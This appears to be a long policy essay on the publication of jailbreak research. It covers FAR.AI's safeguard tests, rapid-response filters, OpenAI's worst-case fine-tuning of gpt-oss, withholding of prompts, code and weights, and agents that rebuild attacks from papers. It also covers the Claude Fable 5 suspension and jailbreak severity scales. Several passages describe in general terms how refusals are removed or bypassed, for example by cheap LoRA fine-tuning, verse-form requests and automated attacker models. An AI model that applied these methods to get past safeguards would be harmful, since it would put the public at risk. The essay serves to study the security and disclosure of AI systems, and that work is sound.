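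The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for combining and testing the techniques, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low, because in a sample that people had also labelled, the automated graders missed about 24% of the successes and wrongly marked only about 2% of the failures as successes. The researchers did not check whether the models' dangerous answers were correct.

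Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable despite the zeros, because the test left out *dynamic* attacks, which adapt to the target's replies. These tend to work better on well-protected models, though they cost more. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had eventually jailbroken every frontier model it tried, although this had become much harder.

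Still, two developers' safeguards withstood 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences, which can include filters on requests and answers and monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal signals. The developers could test these layers against published attacks. The FAR.AI results cannot show how much the publications helped, because the developers also receive private reports from outsiders and employ people to attack their models.

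The other two models, Gemini and Grok, show that publication is not enough. Their developers, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI), could have read the same papers and forum posts, and other companies had publicly described the defences that Timm and colleagues recommend. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a solution existed and each company could have applied it centrally, but neither had fully adopted it. xAI had made progress in biology. The expert's attacks had included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was at least as vulnerable in the other four domains.

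*Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares a type of jailbreak to coercive control in abusive relationships, justifies its own publication by this kind of difference in knowledge. It argues that jailbreaks circulate freely among the people who make them but few others study them, so a paper would help security researchers more than attackers. This is a sound use of the framework if defenders know less than attackers, which is probably true of academics and small companies. The argument is less convincing for the developers of the two robust models, who seem to know the public techniques well.

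A new jailbreak would be most valuable to attackers on the models where the old ones fail. FAR.AI estimates that publishing one for Grok 4.5 would save an attacker about $58, while publishing a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would save him more than $14,000 of random searching. But he could take his request to Grok instead, so the Claude jailbreak adds to his capabilities only for work that Claude does better than every model he can already jailbreak. A researcher who breaks the best-protected model therefore has the most reason for caution when that model is also the most capable. That jailbreak is also the most useful to defenders, because it reveals something that the developer's tests missed.

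FAR.AI's ranking also creates an attention hazard, because a would-be attacker can use it to choose which model to try first. The researchers could withhold the successful prompts, but withholding the ranking would remove the comparison that puts pressure on developers of the more vulnerable models. An attacker could learn much the same by trying a few models, so the added risk is probably small.

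### One example may be enough

A developer who learns of a jailbreak also has to block close variants of it, because attackers will otherwise reword it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could do this from very few examples. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak of each type and had it write about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts to screen requests before they reached the main model.

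The tests covered six types of jailbreak on three models. After one example of each type, the best filter reduced the success rate of similar attacks by an average of 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of altered versions that were not among the examples, such as the same attack with an added layer of encoding, by 93.6%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the same filter on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would need about 77 attempts on average, which might be enough for the developer to notice and close the account. But some attacks may work every time and others never, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first attempt.

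The models date from 2024, and the same researchers chose both the original attacks and the altered ones. A real attacker would notice that a jailbreak had stopped working and could design the next one to evade the filter. Peng and colleagues point out that fast repair doesn't help when a single answer can do great damage. It works better when the attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer has time to intervene.

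This is good news for defenders, but it weakens one argument for publishing. The developer in this experiment needed only one working example, and the filter works equally well whether that example comes from a conference paper, a private report or the developer's own logs. Davies describes his team finding attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on a set of Anthropic's safeguards, reporting them, and working with both companies on fixes, so neither company had to wait for a paper.

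A published paper reaches defenders whom a private report would miss, such as small companies that the researcher did not think to contact and academics who design defences. How much this helps depends on whether those readers act, and the July test suggests that even some very large companies had been slow to do so.

### Models that nobody can patch

Publishing an attack on an open-weight model can improve only later releases, and attackers can keep using the old one. The balance looks better for defenders if publication comes before the model's release, or if it changes how developers decide what to release.

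FAR.AI built its toolkit for removing safeguards partly to achieve this second effect. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* scores a model's dangerous capability as its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology multiplied by its rate of compliance with harmful requests. For example, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly but complies with 5% of harmful requests would score 4%. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 95%, it would score 76%. The difference is the "safety gap", which widened with size among Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models know more, so a developer who tests only the version that refuses will underestimate dangerous capability most in the larger models.

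OpenAI addressed this point before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier assessments had a key flaw because they studied only the version that the developer released. They cited published work on removing safeguards as evidence that attackers could go further. They then *fine-tuned* the larger gpt-oss model (trained it further) to make it as dangerous as they could, as an attacker might.

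The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not have built such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

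The biology training raised several scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's biology tests, the trained model scored one point higher than the company's hosted model o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that people could already download. The cyber training had very little effect. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attacks without hints.

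OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High either. Wallace and colleagues report that the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

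The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. But their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. The researchers warned against judging a model only by how much it improves on existing ones, because a series of small improvements could eventually reach High without any single release seeming to matter.

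Still, this is close to the response to published attacks that supporters of publication would hope for. Other people had shown that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, and OpenAI changed its testing while it could still decide against release. It described its methods only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned weights, so attackers learned little from the study that they could not have learned from earlier papers.

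A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal ablation works because a model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge needed to answer. If the developer removes the relevant documents from the training data, an attacker has less to uncover and has to train the model on the subject himself. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this kind of filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, meaning safeguards that are hard to undo by modifying the weights.

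OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. They found no clear difference in biology once both models had stopped refusing, and concluded that filtering had not produced easy gains.

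This does not refute *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the data on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from, and gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that hide the effect. Two models that differ only in their filtering would make a fairer comparison. But even where filtering works, a model with a web browser can look up some of what its developer removed. Filtering also suits narrow subjects such as dangerous pathogens better than fraud, which uses the same skills as legitimate work such as writing a convincing business letter.

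### Have demonstrations changed decisions?

Researchers often defend attack papers by saying that a working demonstration persuades people whom an argument would not. Lermen hoped his agent would do this too, but there is no sign that it made AI companies more careful. The next version of Meta's model still completed most of the harmful tasks in his follow-up study.

In a more promising example, FAR.AI tested whether leading models would try to persuade simulated users of extreme views, such as support for terrorism, and found that many did so without any jailbreak. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that newer versions of all three companies' models then made far fewer attempts. In some cases the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points.

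The timing suggests that the disclosure had an influence but does not prove it, because companies change their models for many reasons. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that the GPT and Claude models complied with almost no extreme requests, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor. If the disclosure did persuade Google in 2025, the effect did not carry over to its next model.

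OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is better documented, because the people involved wrote down what had influenced them. Published attacks led OpenAI to run a harsher test, and the test contributed to the decision. But nobody outside the company can tell whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

A reported jailbreak also led to export controls on Claude Fable 5, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. He quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who examined what the researchers had done. The model refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers manually turned the repairs into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked. Moussouris considers the controls absurd, because repairing insecure code is one of the most useful things a coding model does for defenders.

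There is at least one documented case of a jailbreak changing government policy, but it is an awkward one for people who publish attacks to persuade. If Moussouris is right, the demonstration was persuasive without showing much capability gain, and the resulting decision took a useful tool away from defenders. An official who cannot judge the technical details may react more to the word "jailbreak" than to what the model did. Persuasion is a benefit only if it leads to better decisions, which requires the audience to understand how serious the weakness is.

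The clearest changes are modest. The companies that worked with Davies's team made fixes for particular attacks after seeing them work. Unlike a general warning about weak safeguards, a working attack gives engineers something to reproduce and a way to check their fix.

### Papers that teach defenders nothing new

Javier Rando, who studies language model security, objects that many jailbreak papers do not even offer this. His *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) compares the field to ImageNet, a long-running contest to label photographs more accurately. Early jailbreak papers showed that refusals were easy to get round, and a few later ones found new ways to do it on a large scale. Since then, he argues, academics have mostly competed for slightly higher success rates. A typical paper makes a small change to an existing method and reports a 5% improvement on models already known to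 be vulnerable.

Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, a type of software flaw that lets an attacker write data where it does not belong. After an early article explained how to exploit them, the important work found new kinds of exploit or ways to prevent them, and researchers did not write hundreds more papers on slightly different overflows. He wants jailbreak researchers to attack defences whose makers claim they are robust, or to study new kinds of system such as agents, rather than devise another jailbreak based on a fictional scenario or encoding. He also notes that people still test defences with an automated attack from 2023 rather than the marginally better versions that followed.

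His complaint is mainly about wasted effort, but it is also relevant to the balance between attackers and defenders. If a paper teaches defenders nothing, even a small benefit to attackers makes publishing it a mistake on security grounds.

FAR.AI's results give him some support. The expert red-teamer relied on a small set of techniques, and five other techniques that only the random search used had little effect or made attacks less successful. The expert's success rates across models and domains also closely followed those of the random search, which suggests that a more skilful attack mostly exploited the same weak points. *Rapid Response* weakens the argument that incremental papers could help developers by giving them variants to train on, because a developer with one example can have a language model write a thousand variants in private.

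In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Rando answers several replies from colleagues. One was that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance and that reviewers should help. He agrees, but thinks his questions could still make people reflect before starting a project. Others argued that even incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely accepts this too, but would prefer newcomers to learn on more promising problems. A student can also learn by reproducing an old attack without publishing a new one.

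Another reply was that systems are becoming more robust. Rando agreed, but he attributed most of the progress to closed products with many components and maintained that nobody had solved the underlying problem. He had made a broader version of this case with Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025). They argued that the problem of attacks on language models is harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problem of fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture, which researchers have still not solved. The makers of FAR.AI's toolkit draw a more hopeful lesson from the work on image models, where they credit a standard set of attacks with stimulating better defences. Both views can be right, because standard attacks can expose ineffective defences without leading to one that always works.

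The closed systems that Rando worries about did much better in FAR.AI's test than he might have expected from the state of the science. Whether a filter or a better-trained model stopped the attack matters little to a member of the public at risk from a jailbroken chatbot. It matters more to users of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

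The July test also shows a gap in Rando's criteria. It used mostly familiar techniques and did not look for a new kind of vulnerability, but it showed that two major developers had left known weaknesses open while two others had largely closed them. Buyers and regulators could not have learned this from another paper reporting a 5% improvement on a single model.

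## What can researchers usefully withhold?

Researchers can publish something useful to defenders without releasing everything they made. They can report that an attack works but withhold the prompts, or describe the method but withhold the code. The table below lists what a paper can release, roughly from least to most usable.

| What the paper releases | What a defender gains | What a replicating scientist gains | What an attacker gains |
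|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A reason to test for it | A claim to investigate | A reason to look for it |
| The general idea | A type of attack to test against | A hypothesis, but not the original experiment | A starting point for his own attempts |
| The detailed method | Enough to rebuild the attack and test a fix | Enough to attempt a replication | The same, if he or his AI model can follow it |
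| Prompts | Exact examples for training a filter | The original inputs | Text to paste into a chat window |
| Code | A test to run on every new model | Settings that the paper left out | Many attacks without understanding the method |
| Modified weights | A measure of what the safeguards were hiding | The exact model to examine | A permanent tool that nobody monitors |
| Harmful outputs | Evidence of how dangerous the answers are | A way to check the grading | The harmful content itself, with no need for a model |

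The table's order is only approximate. Harmful outputs, for example, range from a clumsy threatening letter that no criminal needs to a correct laboratory procedure that could be more dangerous than anything else in the table. Withholding one item also does little good if readers can recreate it from another that is published, and several teams have overlooked this.

### Llama 2 without the weights

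In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had removed nearly all of the refusals from Meta's largest chat model by training it a little further, on one graphics processor and for less than $200. Of 783 harmful requests, Meta's model refused 618 and the retrained model refused three. The retrained model's scores on two tests of general ability did not fall.

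The three researchers decided not to share their model's weights outside the research group, to prevent misuse. They also withheld the training data and the exact method to keep others from repeating the work. They believed the basic concept, the cost and the results would be enough to convince readers, and they admitted that the post might inspire others to try.

The researchers wanted Meta to reconsider releasing the weights of powerful models, and what they released suited that purpose. A policymaker does not need a dataset to understand that someone can undo the safety training for $200.

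Keeping the method secret probably did not delay anyone for long. Yang and colleagues had been working on the same problem independently and published their own approach. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish acknowledged that other people had already released versions of Llama 2 that answered most harmful requests.

Some readers thought that even this post revealed too much. One had found the same weakness but kept quiet because they believed nobody should publicise a safety problem without a solution. Another belonged to a team that planned to take its results privately to politicians.

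A third reader wanted the researchers to publish their 783 test requests, which they had offered to share with anyone who asked. The researchers had written the set because a standard one hardly covered large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, and the reader pointed out that safety researchers could use it to test other models. A list of harmful questions tells an attacker very little, so the team could probably have published it without adding to the risk.

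The team had said it would not share the weights, even privately, but it seems to have been less strict in practice. When a reader suggested an experiment on the model's internal workings, someone evidently on the team asked about the reader's background and added, "I could give you access if you are interested." Nothing in the thread suggests that the reader accepted, but offering access in a comment section is a poor way to protect the weights.

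### Keeping back the prompts

Other teams have published an attack's results and general idea but not its prompts. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent on 15 publicly known software flaws. Using GPT-4, the agent exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. Its code was only 91 lines long, and its instructions were in a detailed prompt. At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the prompt, but offered it to people who asked.

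The published results gave defenders a good reason to install patches sooner, but they did not show how much of the work the agent had done itself. Security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploits for most of the flaws were easy to find online and that the agent could search the web. The agent may have been finding exploits rather than writing them, which would be much less alarming. The prompt and a full record of the agent's actions could have helped to show which it did, so withholding them left readers unsure how large the danger was.

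Withholding a prompt achieves less when people can recreate it from the general idea. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported that models were more likely to answer harmful requests written as verse. They withheld their poems and printed a harmless one as an illustration, but readers can get the idea from the title alone.

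The twenty withheld poems, all handwritten, succeeded about 62% of the time on average across 25 models. Requests that a language model had automatically turned into verse succeeded about 43% of the time. The two sets contained different requests, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how much human skill added. But a reader who knew only the idea could probably have got much of the effect.

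In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) withheld successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals, but announced the release of a model that writes new prompts. This attacker model held conversations of up to ten turns with three hosted models, and four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley argued that publishing the prompts' exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Owiredu-Ashley did not warn the hosted models' developers before publication, because the general approaches were already well known.

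Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker model, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, to write attacks after GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to do so. Anyone who has the model can keep generating prompts, so it is more useful to an attacker than the few prompts the paper omits. It may still not be very useful, since it failed in most of the conversations and drifted off its task in longer trial runs.

The paper is also unclear about the conversation logs. Owiredu-Ashley lists them among the released files and describes them as containing every attack prompt and answer, but also states that the prompts are not in the repository and that the generated content was not distributed. These statements are consistent only if the released logs are incomplete.

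Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, made a similar choice on a larger scale. They released software that searches for jailbreaks automatically, along with the instructions it gives the model that writes the jailbreaks. They withheld the database of successful jailbreaks and said they would share it only with the affected developers.

The researchers had reason to worry about the database. They took the 40 strongest attacks they had found against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and tried them unchanged on hosted models. The attacks drew a nearly complete harmful answer 70% of the time from GPT-5, but only 17.5% of the time from Claude Opus 4.7. However, anybody can run the released software against a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b, where no developer can see the attempts. Withholding the database therefore delays an attacker by roughly the time and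 computing needed to repeat the search. That may stop a casual user and gives developers a head start, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) released the code for *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* and the jailbreak templates it produced. They first "desensitized" the templates by replacing the harmful request in each with a blank. They also encrypted the models' answers so that only the paper's reviewers could read them.

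Removing the requests makes the files less offensive but hardly less useful to an attacker. The text around the request is what gets past the safeguards, and attackers already know what they want to ask. Wang and colleagues took their 520 requests from a public benchmark. Their attack succeeded about 87% of the time on average across eight models with safeguards, and the released templates still contain the text responsible for that success. Encrypting the answers was a better precaution, because some answers are harmful in themselves and few defenders need to read them.

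In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) published how their attack works, including the instructions for each of the six AI agents that carry it out. They accepted that malicious users might exploit these details, but argued that transparency would lead developers to build better safeguards. They left designing a defence to later work.

The filters that Peng and colleagues tested could learn from a single example of an attack, so a developer may need only that example, which researchers can send privately. Khorramrouz and colleagues do not explain why other readers need every detail.

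### Turning papers into working code

Withholding code protects people only if rebuilding it is hard. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could rebuild attacks from papers. In its system, one model reads a jailbreak paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan and sends back corrections. The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to the paper's. If the copy succeeds much less often than the original, another agent tries once to repair it.

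The system produced working copies of 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, without anyone having to write code. The copies' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above. Because the differences in each direction nearly cancelled out, the copies' average success rate was only 0.26 points higher than the published average.

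The agents could consult the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks. The other eight are more relevant to withholding, because the agents had only the paper. The published success rates for those eight average 90%, and the agents' copies average about 86%.

A second test found a larger benefit from withholding code. Fang and colleagues chose five attacks with public code and had the agents rebuild each one with and without it. The copies succeeded 86.3% of the time on average when the agents had the code, and 66.5% when they had only the text. The gap was about five percentage points for two of the attacks and nearly 49 for the most elaborate one. Elaborate attacks are harder to rebuild without code because they depend on many small settings that their papers don't mention.

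The five attacks probably overstate the average value of code. Fang and colleagues included some of them because the copies beat the published results by the widest margins, and they made those copies with the original code. The eight attacks without code could understate that value, because Fang and colleagues do not report how many papers their system failed to reproduce.

Even a 20-point drop in success rate would not hinder most attackers much, because someone who wants an answer to one harmful question can try again or switch to another attack. But if a scientist is checking a published success rate of 90% and her copy succeeds 70% of the time, she cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong or her copy is faulty. Withholding only the code can therefore do more to prevent checking than to prevent misuse.

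These results do not cover attacks that require access to a model's internal calculations, which Fang and colleagues left out. They also did not measure how well the system works when a paper omits both the prompts and the code, since the agents copied prompts word for word from the papers that printed them. The original attacks had mostly targeted GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the rebuilt versions did much worse against newer models. They succeeded 29.5% of the time on average against GPT-5.1 and 9% against gpt-oss-120b, although the best single attack reached 94% on GPT-5.1 and 82% on gpt-oss-120b.

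Withholding code still gives some protection when an attack is complicated or the attacker cannot use a good coding agent. That protection will probably shrink as agents improve, unless developers train them to refuse this kind of work. Fang and colleagues used ordinary hosted models from late 2025. They acknowledged that their system might make misuse easier, and they published its code.

Lermen predicted in 2024 that a user would be able to give a model a paper and have it carry out the method. This is now possible for many published jailbreaks. A team that wants to make an attack hard to rebuild has to omit the details the attack depends on, such as the exact prompts, which also makes the paper harder for honest readers to check.

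### Access by vetting

Researchers can reduce this conflict by giving the details only to people with a good reason to see them. Jailbreak researchers usually do this informally. Someone who wants the *ADVERSA* prompts has to write to Owiredu-Ashley, who decides alone. The paper offers summaries of the two withheld goals to "verified AI safety researchers" but does not explain how anyone becomes verified. Attackers have already got help from Gemini by posing as students and security experts, and they could try to deceive a busy academic in the same way.

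Biology has a more formal example of withholding. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous orders, mostly by comparing each one with known harmful sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft and other organisations showed that AI could help people get round these checks. They used protein-design software to produce more than 70,000 versions of 72 dangerous proteins, including toxins. These versions had different sequences from the originals but might still work.

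The screening software missed many of these versions. Its makers and the researchers then improved it, and it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to remain dangerous. The researchers never made the proteins, so they do not know how many would have worked.

The full results would help other scientists test the screening, but they would also show attackers which designs still get through. The researchers therefore gave the sensitive data and software to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS keeps them in tiers by how much harm they could do. Applicants must state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts review each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement on how they may use the material.

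Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the system. The plan includes rules for publishing material that is no longer dangerous and for finding a new custodian if IBBIS closes. *Science* agreed to publish the paper on these terms.

This arrangement is much better than having to ask the author for access. Researchers have an interest in refusing someone who might prove them wrong, and here another organisation decides. That organisation is not fully independent, because one of the paper's authors works at IBBIS. But applicants know whom to ask and what they have to show, and the data will not disappear when an author changes jobs.

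Vetting takes time and money, and an approved researcher can still leak the files. People without an institution may also struggle to prove they are trustworthy, which matters because hobbyists and independent researchers such as Owiredu-Ashley do some of the work in this field.

These costs are easier to justify for material that stays dangerous. A toxin will be just as poisonous in ten years, but a jailbreak prompt for a hosted model may be useless within months. A committee that took several weeks to review each request for such prompts would spend much of its time protecting ones that no longer worked. Modified weights from a highly capable model and accurate answers about making weapons stay dangerous much longer, so they are better suited to a system like IBBIS's.

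### Results that others cannot check

Without some form of access to what was withheld, readers have to trust the researchers. Khorramrouz and colleagues published their method, but the three researchers did all the human grading themselves because showing the harmful answers to outside annotators risked misuse. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused, but less closely on how well it had answered the harmful request. The quality of the answers matters more for estimating the danger, and people who have designed an attack may tend to overrate its results.

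The team acknowledged this possible bias and tried to limit it with written guidelines and at least two graders for each answer. A few outside experts bound by a confidentiality agreement would have been a stronger check, and they would not have required the team to publish any of the answers.

Owiredu-Ashley's study is small, which makes checking its results especially important. Each of the three models faced each harmful goal once, so a jailbreak rate of 40% means that a model was jailbroken in two of five conversations. Owiredu-Ashley warned readers not to treat such figures as stable. Other researchers could run more conversations, but without the original prompts they cannot tell whether those prompts would succeed again.

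Conferences have responded to problems like these by asking authors to share more. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, expects authors to share their artefacts by default and to explain anything they leave out. It also requires them to discuss the ethics of their work. Wang and colleagues cite the open-science policy of ACM CCS, another large security conference, as a reason for releasing their templates.

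These rules allow exceptions, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used one. In an open-science appendix written with USENIX's requirements in mind, they list what they released and explain why they withheld the successful attacks. Their ethics appendix considers the effects on developers, users, organisations that rely on language models, society and the researchers themselves, who may find harmful answers distressing to read.

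They conclude that the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risks "under reasonable assumptions" about how many defenders will use the work. They do not estimate the benefits or the risks, so a reviewer can see which risks they considered but has little basis for judging whether they weighed them correctly. They add that the right response to evidence of net harm would be to restrict further release, but this would not remove copies people already had.

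These policies don't require authors to publish a working attack. Authors may still feel some pressure to publish one, because reviewers can easily give credit for a complete repository but can't see the benefits of withholding something when no harm occurs. Conferences could reduce this pressure by examining sensitive artefacts in confidence. Wang and colleagues' encrypted archive partly allows this, but the password is in an appendix, so the answers stay private only until the appendix is public.

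A conference committee could also rerun an attack with the withheld prompts, have someone other than the authors grade the answers, and publish the success rate. Readers would then have independent evidence that the attack worked. Later researchers would still need the prompts to test them on a new model.

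## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

A committee can rerun a jailbreak to confirm that it works, but working jailbreaks range in severity from those that teach an attacker nothing new to those that give him a weapon he could not otherwise get. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe one jailbreak was. They had no common scale to help settle the disagreement, and the public lost access to one of the most capable models for two and a half weeks.

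### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. A serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

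On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Late on the afternoon of 12 June, the White House told Anthropic that export controls now covered both models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

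The two sides describe that day differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

Anthropic assessed the jailbreak in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found these vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety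 margin, and it argued that the jailbreak had only got requests of this kind through.

Anthropic had made much the same argument to officials on 12 June but had not persuaded them. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

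The government seems to have judged severity by what the model could do, while Anthropic judged it by what the jailbreak had produced. A technique that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws might also get it to find flaws that no other model can, in which case rerunning Amazon's examples on weaker models would understate the danger. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes used only the flaws in Amazon's report. A better test would apply the technique to much harder targets and compare the results with those of other public models and of Mythos 5.

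The outside assessments favour Anthropic, though none of them was a test of that kind. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who considers the controls absurd, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, however. On 26 June, before Anthropic published its comparisons, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested.

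To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and that users had already found the first release too restrictive. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the new classifier hardly hinders attackers, even though it inconveniences programmers.

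### Anthropic's scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. It was working on the draft with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, and Fortune (2026) reported that the companies also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

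A jailbreak earns points on four criteria. The first is *capability gain*, measured against everything the attacker already has, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because an attacker who needs expertise to pick out the good answers still supplies much of the skill.

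*Breadth* is the number of different targets or types of attack that the same technique works for, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily someone could find the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0.

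The four scores add up to a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it, for instance, when no fix will be available soon or when the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and the example assumes that no other tool or model could have found it that month. A jailbroken model that found it then would have provided a large capability gain. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

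*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports other examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

### The Frontier Model Forum's scale

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework is strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, although nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write it. The framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure a jailbreak's severity, while ease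 of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | About what the model could do without safeguards |
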